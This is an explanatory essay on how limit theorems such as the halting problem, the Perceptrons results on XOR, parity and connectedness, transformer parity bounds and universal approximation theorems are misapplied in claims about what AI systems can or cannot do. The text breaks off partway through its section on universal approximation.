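# How formal limit theorems are misread in arguments about what AI can do

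## How a theorem becomes a claim about AI

A limit theorem proves that, under stated assumptions, objects of a certain kind cannot do a certain thing. The central limit theorem of statistics is unrelated. The first famous limit theorems date from the 1930s, when the logician Kurt Gödel showed that no formal system of a certain kind can prove all the truths of arithmetic, and Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that no mechanical procedure can sort every mathematical statement into provable and unprovable. Later researchers added results about how long computations must take and what a machine can learn from examples. People have used such theorems to argue against artificial intelligence since before the field had a name. They have argued that a machine can never match a human mathematician, that neural networks are a dead end, that chatbots will always make things up, and that software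 cannot improve itself.

The theorems are about mathematical objects, and many of the errors arise when people apply them to real machines.

### The objects

A program is a finite text of instructions that a computer can follow mechanically. Theorists often consider only programs that answer yes or no, which is less restrictive than it may seem. *What does "Undecidable" mean, anyway*, a newsletter explainer for non-specialists, turns addition into a yes-or-no question by asking whether x + y = z. A program solves such a question only if it answers correctly on every possible input, including those nobody will ever type.

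A function is computable if some program can work out its value for every input in finite time, even if that is a billion years. A yes-or-no question about infinitely many cases is undecidable if no single program answers it correctly in every case. A formal system is a fixed set of axioms, or starting statements, with rules a machine could follow to derive theorems from them. The system is consistent if it never proves a contradiction, and sound if everything it proves is true.

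A neural network is a function made of many small arithmetic units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results and applies a simple fixed function to the sum. Training adjusts the weights to bring the network's outputs on a set of examples closer to the desired ones. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. To write a reply, the software runs the network repeatedly, adding one token each time. Companies usually deploy the network with tools such as web search, code execution and a calculator, but several limit theorems cover only the network itself.

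### A theorem and its bridging premise

A chessboard with two diagonally opposite corner squares removed cannot be covered with dominoes that are each the size of two neighbouring squares. This is a limit theorem, and counting colours is enough to prove it. Every domino covers one black square and one white, so the 31 dominoes needed for the remaining 62 squares would cover 31 of each colour. But the two missing corners had the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other.

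The domino theorem is a conditional. *If* a board has a certain shape, and *if* the dominoes are rigid and may neither overlap nor stick out over the edge, *then* no covering exists. The conditions after "if" are the theorem's hypotheses. Suppose a newspaper reports that mathematicians have proved robots unable to tile a kitchen floor. The report also assumes that the floor is a board of this kind and the tiles are dominoes of this kind. This assumption is a bridging premise, an added, unproved statement that a real system is an object of the kind the theorem describes. The theorem cannot supply this premise, because the proof covers only the objects it defines. Someone has to check the actual floor and tiles. A robot with a tile cutter falls outside the hypotheses, so it can tile the floor without contradicting the theorem.

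Some bridging premises are easy to justify. An LLM running on a computer is plainly a program, so it is subject to any limit that holds for all programs. The premises that are harder to justify usually concern whether the task the theorem rules out is the one people wanted the machine to do.

### The order of "every" and "some"

Every person has a mother, but it does not follow that some woman is the mother of every person. Logicians call words such as "every", "some" and "no" quantifiers, and the example shows how much can depend on their order. Two statements about programs differ in the same way:

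- No program settles every case. (For every program there is a case on which it fails.)
- Some case defeats every program. (There is a case on which all programs fail.)

Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine correctly, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Any program that attempts this fails on at least one case, but that case may differ from one program to the next. There is no single case on which every program fails, as two trivial programs show. One always answers "stops" and the other always answers "runs forever", so one of them is right about any given case.

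Neither of these programs is useful or can justify its answers, but Turing's theorem concerns only whether answers are correct. The popular version of the theorem is wrong even if answers must be justified. For many programs, one can tell without running them whether they will halt, and programmers can follow rules that guarantee halting in advance. *What does "Undecidable" mean, anyway* reports that people often take the halting problem to mean that one can never tell whether a program will halt without running it.

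### Diagonalisation

A question is decidable if some program can answer it, so a proof that it is undecidable has to rule out every possible program, including those nobody has written yet. The usual method is diagonalisation, which Georg Cantor published in 1891 in a proof about infinite sequences of digits. It builds an object that differs from every item on a list in at least one place.

Suppose that four programs, A to D, each answer 0 or 1 on four inputs:

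| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **0** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | **1** | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | **0** | 1 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 1 | **1** |
| Flipped diagonal | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The diagonal, in bold, runs 0, 1, 0, 1. Flipping each digit gives 1, 0, 1, 0. This new row differs from A's row on input 1, from B's on input 2, and so on, so it matches no program on the list. Lecture slides from the University of Washington (2011) describe each row as the fingerprint of its program.

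The argument does not depend on the number four. Suppose a procedure lists programs without end, and each program always finishes with a 0 or a 1. The flipped diagonal is then computable, because its value at input *n* can be found by fetching the *n*th program, running it on input *n* and flipping the answer. The list therefore omits a computable function.

The flipped diagonal agrees with program D on three of the four inputs. Diagonalisation guarantees only that the flipped diagonal differs from each program on the list on at least one input, and that input may be one that no user would ever enter.

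*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) applies the method to a list of language models that includes every stage of every model's training. It concludes that "no matter how large or how well-trained an LLM becomes", it will hallucinate on some queries, which in common use means stating something plausible and false. The method does produce a function that every model on the list gets wrong for at least one input. But the conclusion about hallucination in the common sense also needs a strong bridging premise, that this function, built from the models' own answers solely to contradict them, represents the truth about something people ask.

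### Hard inputs and large inputs

Computer scientists mostly judge a method by its worst case, meaning its performance on the hardest input. The alternative is the average case, meaning its average performance over inputs with stated weights. The two can differ greatly. *Computational foundations of the human world* (2026) gives the example of testing whether two diagrams of dots and connecting lines are isomorphic, which means that relabelling the dots of one turns it into the other. A computer can test almost all pairs quickly, but no known method runs in polynomial time on the hardest pairs. Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. A worst-case theorem establishes that hard inputs exist, but not how often they occur, which depends on whether, for example, a customer or an attacker supplies the inputs.

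Not every hardness result can be dismissed as "only the worst case", though. Aaronson (2011) stresses in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that some problems are hard on ordinary inputs too. Modern cryptography depends on the belief that such problems exist, and for a few, such as calculating discrete logarithms, mathematicians have shown that random inputs are as hard as the hardest. The claim that a problem is easy in the typical case therefore needs its own evidence.

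Input size raises a similar difficulty. An asymptotic statement describes how the resources a method needs grow as its input grows without bound. Aaronson compares a method that takes 1.00000001ⁿ steps on an input of size *n* with one that takes *n*¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps. Theorists class the first as inefficient because it is exponential and the second as efficient because it is polynomial. Yet at *n* = 1,000 the exponential method needs barely more than one step, while the polynomial method needs a number of steps 30,001 digits long. The exponential method becomes the slower one only when *n* passes about 31 trillion.

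Logically, then, an asymptotic theorem need not imply anything about inputs of the size that people care about. Aaronson grants this but doesn't think it settles the matter. He argues that growth rates like these two rarely occur in practice, and that polynomial-time algorithms have been fast enough so often that theorists became comfortable treating "polynomial time" as equivalent to "fast enough". Someone who rejects the conclusion of the best approximate theory available should explain where the theory fails, such as that the constants are unusually favorable or that the hard inputs never arise.

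A problem can be hard even when a limit theorem doesn't apply to it. No program can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof in a standard formal system. Whether a statement has a proof of at most *n* symbols is decidable, because a computer can try every string up to that length. Gödel raised this version in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann. But in binary there are 2ⁿ strings of length *n* alone, and with *n* = 1,000 the search would take far longer than the current age of the universe. Whether a much faster method exists is essentially the open problem of P versus NP.

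### Five questions

*The Problem with “Mathematically Proven” Claims About LLMs*, an essay from Web Directions, which organises conferences for software professionals, describes the usual steps by which a theorem becomes a headline, with examples on self-improvement, hallucination and AI agents. A researcher takes the most extreme version of the claim they dispute, because that is the version the mathematics can handle, and proves a theorem about it, usually a correct one. Bloggers and journalists then repeat the result without its assumptions, so "for this class of systems" becomes "for AI". Finally, someone invokes the laws of the universe, which makes a narrow, conditional result seem more authoritative than its proof justifies.

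The essay proposes four questions to ask of any such claim. They head the following list, and the fifth is much older.

1. What exactly did the researchers model?
2. What assumptions did the proof require?
3. Do the systems that people actually run satisfy those assumptions?
4. What do the researchers themselves say about the scope of their result?
5. Would the same argument apply to human beings?

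In every example the essay examines, deployed systems failed to satisfy the assumptions and the researchers had disclaimed the strong reading. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) fits that description better than its title suggests. It offers Gödel's theorems only as a "historical analogy" and denies that its own results follow from them or have the same scope. But the essay discusses only three cases, and its view of researchers in general is too favorable. The sweeping sentence about models "no matter how large" comes from the technical paper itself, not from a journalist. Web Directions also treats the proof as almost certainly correct, which is a reasonable assumption but still an assumption, particularly for preprints that no referee has checked.

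The fifth question is whether the limit also applies to humans. Turing (1950), in *Computing machinery and intelligence*, answered people who cited Gödel against thinking machines by saying that limits on machines do not by themselves show the human intellect to be superior. By the domino theorem, the robot cannot tile the floor without a cutter, and neither can a person. Web Directions applies the test to a definition that counts any failure to compute a computable function as a hallucination. By that definition, a pocket calculator hallucinates, and so does a person who cannot factorise a fifteen-digit number.

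If the argument applies to people too, it gives no reason to rank machines below them, and it cannot show that general intelligence is out of reach, assuming that people have it. Anyone who still wants to claim that machines are limited in a way people are not has to name a hypothesis that holds for machines but not for people.

The comparison with people also has limits. *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026), which derives limits on LLMs from incompleteness, accepts that the same limits hold for human mathematical reasoning "if modeled as a finite syntactic system". That condition is another bridging premise, this time about people, and it is open to dispute. The paper argues that its analysis still matters because it shows that the limits apply to LLMs, including LLMs working with verifiers. That is a fair reply for some purposes, since an engineer who needs a guarantee that a system will never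 fail isn't helped by learning that people fail too. But it gives no reason to think that machines are any worse off than people.

People also draw too much from theorems about what machines *can* do. The universal approximation theorems establish, roughly, that for any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs, some neural network comes as close to it as one likes. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), which defends the view that artificial general intelligence is impossible, lists these theorems among the grounds on which opponents reject that view, and replies that the opponents' argument "establishes nothing". Whether or not the paper's own thesis is right, the opponents do need bridging premises: that general intelligence is a function of the right kind, and that training on the available data would find a network that computes it.

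## The perceptron theorems of 1969 and the dismissal of neural networks

In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, an early neural network that learned to classify images. In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) proved theorems about what such machines cannot compute. The theorems are correct, but many people took them to show that neural networks as a whole, the technology behind today's language models, were a dead end.

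### Rosenblatt's machine

Rosenblatt's Mark 1 perceptron had a "retina" of 400 input units in a 20-by-20 grid. Fixed connections carried signals from the retina to 512 association units, each of which received signals from at most 40 input units. Eight output units each computed a weighted sum of the association units' signals and fired if the total exceeded a threshold. Training changed only the weights between the association units and the output units.

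Rosenblatt and his colleagues proved that if any setting of these weights classifies all the examples correctly, the learning rule will find such a setting after finitely many corrections. Minsky and Papert thought this guarantee much weaker than it sounded. A real machine has only finitely many settings, so it could find the right one by trying them all, and for some tasks the learning time grows faster than exponentially with the size of the retina. The guarantee also does not apply when no setting works, which is the case Minsky and Papert's own theorems describe.

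### One unit and XOR

The simplest such case is exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Connect a single output unit directly to inputs x₁ and x₂. It outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above 0, and 0 if not, where w₁ and w₂ are the weights and b is the threshold with its sign reversed. To compute XOR, the unit has to satisfy four conditions:

- inputs 0 and 0 must give 0, so b ≤ 0
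- inputs 1 and 0 must give 1, so w₁ + b > 0
- inputs 0 and 1 must give 1, so w₂ + b > 0
- inputs 1 and 1 must give 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0

Adding the two conditions for unequal inputs gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, while adding the two for equal inputs gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. No values of w₁, w₂ and b satisfy both, so training cannot find values that work.

One unit between the inputs and the output, called a hidden unit, is enough to solve the problem. In one solution, the hidden unit fires only when both inputs are 1, and it sends its signal to the output unit with a weight of −2. The output unit also receives both inputs directly, with weights of 1, and fires if its total exceeds 0.5.

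| Inputs | Hidden unit | Total at the output unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | 0 |

None of this was news in 1969. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, cites a 1961 review by J. K. Hawkins that used XOR to illustrate the limits of single-layer networks and added that networks with more layers can compute any logical function. (The universal approximation theorems later established something similar for continuous functions.)

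Under the definition in *Perceptrons*, a perceptron can compute XOR, though people often summarise the book as a proof that it cannot. The book defines a perceptron as any machine that applies a set of yes-or-no tests to the input and compares a weighted sum of the results with a threshold. The network in the table is such a machine, because its hidden unit tests whether both inputs are 1.

### Order, parity and connectedness

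If the tests could be anything, one of them could compute the whole answer and the weighted sum would be unnecessary, so Minsky and Papert limited the tests. The order of a perceptron is the largest number of input points on which any of its tests depends, and the order of a task is the lowest order of any perceptron that can perform it. XOR has order 2. Deciding whether a figure is convex has order 3 at most, because a figure is not convex only if some point outside it lies on a straight line between two points inside it, and a perceptron's tests can check for this three points at a time.

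Parity, the question of whether an odd number of inputs are 1, extends XOR to *n* inputs. Its order is *n*, so at least one test must depend on every input. The proof supposes that a perceptron of order *k* computes parity:

1. Any yes-or-no test on *k* inputs equals a weighted sum of products of at most *k* inputs. XOR, for example, is x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂. The perceptron's total is therefore also a sum of such products.
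2. Shuffling the inputs doesn't change how many of them are 1, so the total must fall on the correct side of the threshold after every shuffle. The average of the totals over all shuffles then does so too.
3. This average depends only on *t*, the number of inputs that are 1, and it is a polynomial in *t* of degree at most *k*.
4. The polynomial must be at or below the threshold when *t* is 0, above it when *t* is 1, at or below it when *t* is 2, and so on up to *n*. It crosses that level *n* times, which requires a degree of at least *n*. Hence *k* is at least *n*.

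This theorem applies to the Mark 1. Its association units each received at most 40 of the 400 points, so it could not have computed the parity of its whole retina with any weights. Allowing larger tests brings another difficulty, which is the size of the weights. If the tests are simple products of inputs, and the total must be at least 1 for odd counts and at most 0 for even ones, the weight on the product of all *n* inputs must be at least 2ⁿ⁻¹ in size, as Liu shows in an online guide to the book's proofs. For 400 inputs, that is a number with 121 digits.

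But the theorem covers only machines with one layer of tests and one weighted sum. A deeper network can combine pairs of inputs using XOR networks like the one above, then combine the results in pairs the same way until one answer remains. For 400 inputs this takes 399 small networks in nine levels, and no unit receives more than three signals.

The book's other main example is connectedness, or whether all the parts of a figure join up. One theorem concerns perceptrons whose tests each cover only a small region of the retina. Its proof compares four figures, each of which can be pictured as three long horizontal bars with a short vertical link at each end. Each link joins the middle bar to either the top bar or the bottom bar. With both links up, the bottom bar is disconnected from the rest. Moving either link down connects all three bars, but moving both down disconnects the top bar.

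The bars are so long that no test covers both ends, so moving one link changes the perceptron's total by the same amount wherever the other link is. Let w₁ and w₂ be the changes from moving each link, and let b be the total with both links up minus the threshold. The perceptron then has to satisfy the same four inequalities that rule out XOR. Minsky and Papert extended the result to perceptrons limited by order, which is the largest number of points any one test depends on. On a 100-by-100 retina whose opposite edges join, a perceptron needs tests that each depend on many hundreds of points.

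Simple programs on ordinary computers can recognise all of these patterns, as *Perceptrons* itself points out, and Liu describes one that decides connectedness while storing only two grid locations at a time. People are not good at recognising them either. The mathematician David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt, objected in a 1970 review that nobody can perceive whether the number of dots in a newspaper photograph is odd or even. He added that the cover of *Perceptrons* shows one connected pattern and one disconnected pattern that are virtually impossible to tell apart by eye. This is a good answer to anyone who uses the theorems to rank perceptrons below human vision. But a person can also count the dots one by one or trace the pattern with a finger, whereas a perceptron cannot work step by step.

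### "Sterile"

The book offered an opinion, labelled as such, about the prospects of research on networks with several trainable layers. In a passage near the end, which Olazaran quotes, Minsky and Papert list the perceptron's attractions, including its learning theorem, and see no reason to suppose that these carry over to machines with many layers. They give their "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", add that researchers should try to explain or refute it, and allow that someone may yet discover a powerful convergence theorem for such machines.

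Minsky and Papert were less careful in a 1971 report to funding agencies. They wrote that virtually nothing was known about machines with a hidden layer of threshold units, but that they believed these could do little more than a low-order perceptron. That belief was wrong, and parity is a counterexample. A network with *n* inputs can compute parity using *n* hidden units, where unit 1 fires when at least one input is 1, unit 2 when at least two are, and so on. The output unit adds the signals of the odd-numbered units and subtracts those of the even-numbered ones, so the total is 1 if an odd number of inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise.

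The real obstacle was training, because nobody had a good general rule for deciding which hidden weights to change when a multilayer network gave a wrong answer. Back-propagation, which David Rumelhart and colleagues made popular in 1986, supplies such a rule by calculating how a small change to any weight would affect the error. It worked, but without the kind of convergence guarantee that Rosenblatt had proved and the book had asked for. Rumelhart's group declared the pessimism of 1969 misplaced. In an epilogue to the 1988 edition of *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert defended their position and predicted that networks trained in this way would fail to scale up to large problems. The large language models of the 2020s, which are trained with back-propagation, have refuted that prediction.

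### Did the book end neural network research?

According to *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, a chapter of online university course notes, the theorems were correct, but researchers' interpretation of them led to a near-complete abandonment of neural networks for over a decade. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) retold this story as a fairy tale in which he and Minsky were the huntsman sent to kill Snow White so that her jealous sister could keep the Defense Department's research money.

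The dates do not fit the story well. Olazaran interviewed many of those involved and found that two of the three main early projects had stopped before the book appeared. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University repeatedly failed to train multilayer networks, and by about 1966 was having more success with adaptive antennas. The Stanford Research Institute ran out of money for its neural network machine at about the same time. It hired one of Minsky's students to teach its staff the programming language LISP and went on to build the robot Shakey. Rosenblatt carried on, but an official of the Office of Naval Research, his main funder, recalled that well before 1969 he had already failed to attract larger grants. He died in a boating accident in 1971.

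This evidence does not entirely clear the two critics. Their arguments had circulated for years before publication, and researchers told Olazaran that the criticisms were having an effect by the mid-1960s. Minsky said in 1981 that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons and that the book had put a stop to them. Olazaran calls the book the "last push" in a decline that was already under way, and he notes that individual researchers in Europe, Japan and the United States kept working on neural networks through the 1970s.

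Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, attributes the "official" reading of the proofs to the rise of symbolic AI, a rival approach in which programs manipulate symbols using explicit rules. On this account, researchers in the winning field came to treat the proofs as a reason to abandon neural networks, and people rewrote the history after the networks revived in the late 1980s. His earlier study goes further, arguing that nothing in the 1969 critique was intrinsically compelling. That is too strong a claim about the theorems, which hold regardless of which field receives funding, but it is fair about the extension from single-layer perceptrons to all neural networks, for which there was no proof.

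### Transformers and parity

Parity later became a test case for the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. Its self-attention layers combine information from different positions in a text by taking weighted averages. One symbol has an influence of roughly 1/*n* on an average over *n* positions, yet changing a single bit always reverses the parity of a string. Hahn (2019) used this difficulty to prove limit theorems in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, and described their most immediate implications as theoretical. According to the summary in Chiang and Cholak's *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022), a transformer's decisions on such tasks become less and less confident as strings grow longer, until its score approaches that of a coin toss.

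But a decision can be correct without being confident. Chiang and Cholak built a transformer that computes parity with perfect accuracy. They then made its confidence as high as they liked by adding layer normalisation, a standard component that rescales the signals inside the network.

Their weights were designed by hand, which leaves open whether training would find them, a question that was also open in the 1960s. Later work by Hahn and Rofin suggests that such weights would be difficult to find by training, because small changes to them cause steep changes in the error. The task becomes far easier if the model can write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before its answer. For the string 1011, it can write the parity of the first bit, then of the first two bits, and so on, giving 1, 1, 0, 1. Each new digit is the XOR of the previous digit and the next bit of the string, so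 the model never has to combine more than two bits at once.

Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, analysed how a one-layer transformer learns the parity of *k* of its input bits. They proved that any training method based on gradients (the error slopes that back-propagation calculates) needs many steps if it works with finite precision and is given only the final answers. A single update is enough if the training also rewards correct intermediate parities and supplies the true value of each before the model attempts the next. Without those values, the model can still learn efficiently if extra data lets it check its intermediate steps. Experiments supported the analysis.

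*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) extends the theory to the parity of all the input bits. It gives a favourable bound on learning with chain of thought and a much weaker one without it, but the weaker bound does not prove that learning without chain of thought must fail.

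## Universal approximation and the claim that neural networks can learn anything

Adding one hidden unit to a perceptron is enough to solve XOR. Twenty years after *Perceptrons*, several mathematicians proved that a network with a single hidden layer can approximate almost any function as closely as one likes, provided the layer can have as many units as it needs. People draw two unsupported conclusions from these universal approximation theorems. Some conclude that neural networks can learn anything. Others notice that the theorems cover only a bounded range of inputs and conclude that networks must fail outside it.

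### The theorem

The best-known version comes from Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*. It concerns networks with *d* inputs, each a number between 0 and 1, and one layer of *n* hidden units. Every hidden unit applies the same function σ, called the activation function, to its weighted sum plus a constant, and the network's output is a weighted sum of the results:

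G(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + a₂σ(w₂·x + b₂) + … + aₙσ(wₙ·x + bₙ)

Here x is the list of inputs, each w is a list of *d* weights, w·x is the weighted sum they give, and each a and b is a single number. Cybenko assumed that σ is continuous, meaning that it makes no jumps, and sigmoidal, meaning that it approaches 0 for very negative numbers and 1 for very large ones. The theorem then runs:

*For every continuous function f on the cube [0, 1]ᵈ and every ε > 0, there is a sum G of this form such that |G(x) − f(x)| < ε for every x in the cube.*

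The order of "every" and "there is" matters here too. The network may depend on the function and the tolerance ε, so a different function or smaller tolerance may need a different and much larger network. Cybenko put no limit on the number of units or the size of the weights.

His proof uses advanced functional analysis, but *An elementary proof of a universal approximation theorem* (Monico, 2024) gives an undergraduate-level argument for networks with three hidden layers. Suppose the lowest error that networks can approach on some continuous function is α, with α above 0. Take a network whose error is below 4α/3 everywhere. The inputs where its output is too high by at least α/3 and those where it is too low by at least α/3 form two separate regions. Monico shows that some network has an output H above 5/6 on the first region and below 1/6 on the second. Subtract αH from the original output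 and add α/2. On the first region, the excess is now below 4α/3 − 5α/6 + α/2, which equals α. Similar sums show that the new network's error is below α at all other inputs too, which contradicts the assumption. The argument proves that a good network exists but does not give its number of units.

Other researchers soon relaxed the conditions on σ. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, allowed any function that rises from 0 to 1 without ever falling, including one that jumps. Hornik (1991) extended the result to continuous activation functions that are bounded and not constant. Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function*, then showed that a continuous activation function gives universal approximation if and only if it is not a polynomial.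 Polynomials fail because adding more units doesn't raise the degree. If σ is a polynomial of degree 3, any sum of such units is also a polynomial of degree at most 3, so it can't follow a curve with ten bends. The 1993 result covers the popular ReLU activation, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0.

Requiring the target function to be continuous is less restrictive than it looks. A classifier that must answer "cat" or "dog" jumps from one answer to the other, so a continuous network cannot match it everywhere. But Cybenko also proved that a network can come within ε of such a function except on a set of inputs whose total volume is below ε. This result does not specify where those inputs lie, and an attacker could look for them.

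### Ten steps or ten billion cells

*Universal Approximation* (Sutherland, 2025), a set of lecture notes for a university course, gives a much simpler proof for a single input. Let *g* be a function on the interval from 0 to 1 whose slope is never steeper than 1, and let the tolerance be 0.1. The network has ten threshold units, placed at 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9. Each unit outputs 1 if the input is at or above its position and 0 if not. The first unit has the output weight *g*(0), the second *g*(0.1) − *g*(0), the third *g*(0.2) − *g*(0.1), and so on.

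When the input is 0.37, the first four units are on, and their weights add up to *g*(0.3) because the other terms cancel. The input is 0.07 away from 0.3 and the slope is at most 1, so the output is wrong by at most 0.07. Across all inputs, the network's output is a staircase that stays within 0.1 of the curve. In general, for a slope of at most M and a tolerance of ε, this construction needs M/ε units, rounded up. Sigmoidal units can approximate the steps if large enough weights make the units very steep.

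With more than one input, the steps become cells of a grid. If each input's range is divided into ten parts, two inputs give 100 cells and ten inputs give 10¹⁰, so a network that stores one value per cell needs at least ten billion units for ten inputs. A greyscale image of only 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, which give 10⁷⁸⁴ cells.

Sutherland stresses that arbitrary continuous functions really do require this explosion, known as the curse of dimensionality, so it is not just a flaw in the proof. A counting argument shows why. Dividing the cube into boxes of side 0.25 gives 4ᵈ boxes for *d* inputs. A function can have a bump in each box that is 0.125 high at the centre, points either up or down, and slopes away to 0 at the edges. These functions are as gentle as *g* above, since changing any one input changes the output by no more than the same amount. A network within 0.1 of such a function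 must have the right sign at the centre of every box, so each pattern of bumps needs a different network. Specifying a pattern takes 4ᵈ bits, one per box. For 100 inputs that is about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ bits, and nearly all of these functions need a network whose weights take up roughly that much storage. No architecture can avoid this, whether it is a single hidden layer or a transformer.

At the end of his paper, Cybenko wrote that he had dealt only with whether approximations exist, and that he strongly suspected most approximation problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms".

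### Functions that need fewer units

But the functions that matter in practice, unlike 10⁶⁰ arbitrary bumps, may have structure that lets a smaller network approximate them, and two kinds of theorem show how.

In 1993 Andrew Barron published a bound on how approximation error falls as hidden units are added, which Sutherland singles out as perhaps the most important of the further results on universal approximation. The reasoning is similar to that behind an opinion poll, whose accuracy depends on the number of people asked and hardly at all on the size of the country. If a function is the average of infinitely many hidden units, each scaled so that its output lies between −C and C, then averaging *n* of these units picked at random gives an expected squared error of at most C²/*n* for any given input. The same bound holds for the expected error averaged over all inputs, so at least one choice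 of *n* units must have an average squared error no larger than C²/*n*. With C = 1, some choice of 100 units therefore gives a typical (root-mean-square) error of at most 0.1, whether the function has ten input variables or ten thousand.

Barron described a class of functions to which such an argument applies, using a constant C that measures how much a function oscillates at high frequencies. The bound limits the average error, not the error on the hardest input, and C can grow very quickly with the number of inputs. Whether translation or medical diagnosis belongs to the class with a small C depends on those tasks, and the theorem does not settle it.

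Adding layers can also reduce the number of units a network needs. Two ReLU units can compute 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 0.5 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0.5 to 1, forming one tooth. Feeding the result into a second copy of the same pair gives two teeth, and each further copy doubles the number. Twenty copies, or 40 units in 20 layers, produce 524,288 teeth with 1,048,576 straight sides.

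A network with one hidden layer of ReLU units needs far more units than a deep network to approximate the sawtooth. With a single input, its graph bends at most once per unit, so *n* units give at most *n* + 1 straight pieces. To stay within less than 0.5 of the sawtooth, the graph has to cross the height of 0.5 on every one of the 1,048,576 sides, and a straight piece can cross it only once, so the network needs at least 1,048,575 units. The computer scientist Matus Telgarsky based well-known theorems on such sawtooth functions. Results like these, called depth separations, show that deep networks need far fewer units for some functions, but they don't show that ordinary tasks resemble a sawtooth.

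### The Kolmogorov-Arnold theorem

An older theorem seems to promise even more, because it gives an exact formula with a fixed number of parts. The Kolmogorov-Arnold representation theorem, which goes back to work by Andrei Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold in the 1950s, states that every continuous function of *d* inputs between 0 and 1 is a sum of 2*d* + 1 terms, each of the form

Φ(φ₁(x₁) + φ₂(x₂) + … + φ_d(x_d))

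where Φ and all the φs are continuous functions of one variable. The inner functions φ differ from term to term but are the same for every target function. Only the outer functions Φ depend on the target. Multiplication gives an idea of how addition and functions of one variable can replace a function of two: xy equals ½(x + y)² − ½x² − ½y².

*Addressing common misinterpretations of KART and UAT in neural network literature* (Ismailov, 2024) collects ways researchers misstate the Kolmogorov-Arnold representation theorem. Many of its examples come from work on Kolmogorov-Arnold networks (KANs), which are named after the theorem and train functions of one variable in place of ordinary weights. The 2024 paper that introduced KANs concludes from the theorem that "the only true multivariate function is addition", since every other function can be written with sums and functions of one variable.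 But the original theorem covers only continuous functions, and division, for example, is not continuous where the divisor is 0.

Other papers state the theorem for continuous functions on any bounded region, but the region must also include its boundary. The function 1/(xy) is continuous for x and y strictly between 0 and 1, but it grows without limit as x or y approaches 0, so it cannot be extended to a continuous function on the closed square.

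Both claims are true. A later theorem by Ismailov extends the representation to discontinuous functions, with discontinuous outer functions, and the statement about bounded regions follows from a similar extension. The error is that researchers cite one theorem for what a different one established. This is fairly harmless here, though a reader who checked the cited proof would not find the claim in it.

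Treating the theorem as evidence that KANs work well would be a more serious mistake. Hornik and colleagues had already objected in 1989 to people who cited Kolmogorov in support of ordinary neural networks. They pointed out that the formula needs a different, unknown outer function for each target, whereas engineers use a few standard activation functions and add units until the fit is good enough. The inner functions are also awkward because they cannot in general be smooth. Experiments are needed to determine whether KANs outperform other networks.

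Ismailov also disputes the claim, repeated in nearly every textbook, that greater accuracy always requires more units. The claim holds for networks with one hidden layer and at least two inputs, where no fixed number of units is enough, whatever the activation function. But with two hidden layers and a specially constructed activation function, 3*d* + 2 units can approximate every continuous function of *d* inputs to any accuracy. For ten inputs that is 32 units, compared with the ten billion cells of the grid. Shen, Yang and Zhang (2021) proved a similar result for a simpler activation function, using networks of depth 11 and width 36*d*(2*d* + 1), which gives a width of 7,560 for ten inputs.

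*Surprising Properties of Two-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, a UC San Diego blog post, explains how a single activation function can be used to approximate any continuous function. One can list all polynomials with rational coefficients and lay them end to end along the number line, the first between 0 and 1, the next between 1 and 2, and so on, to form the activation function. Some polynomial on the list comes as close as desired to any given continuous function of one variable, so a unit can approximate that function by shifting its input to that polynomial's interval. The Kolmogorov-Arnold theorem reduces functions of many variables to functions of one.

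This does not contradict the counting argument about bumps, because the information is stored in the digits of the shift, which can run to any length, instead of in the number of units. Ismailov is right about the mathematics, but computers usually store a weight in 32 bits or fewer, and at fixed precision a more detailed function needs more weights. The textbook warning therefore holds for the networks that engineers build, even though the theorem behind it doesn't strictly imply it.

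### From "some network exists" to "networks can learn anything"

LibreTexts' *Two caveats*, an online version of part of a textbook by Michael Nielsen, introduces the subject with the statement that neural networks "can compute any function at all". Nielsen observes that almost any process can count as computing a function, and gives the examples of naming a piece of music from a short sample, translating Chinese into English and describing the plot of a film. He is careful to add that the existence of a network that translates Chinese does not provide a way to construct it or even to recognise it. The popular argument leaves this out:

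1. Every ability is a function from inputs to outputs.
2. For every function, some neural network computes it as accurately as one likes.
3. So a large enough network, with enough training, will acquire any ability.

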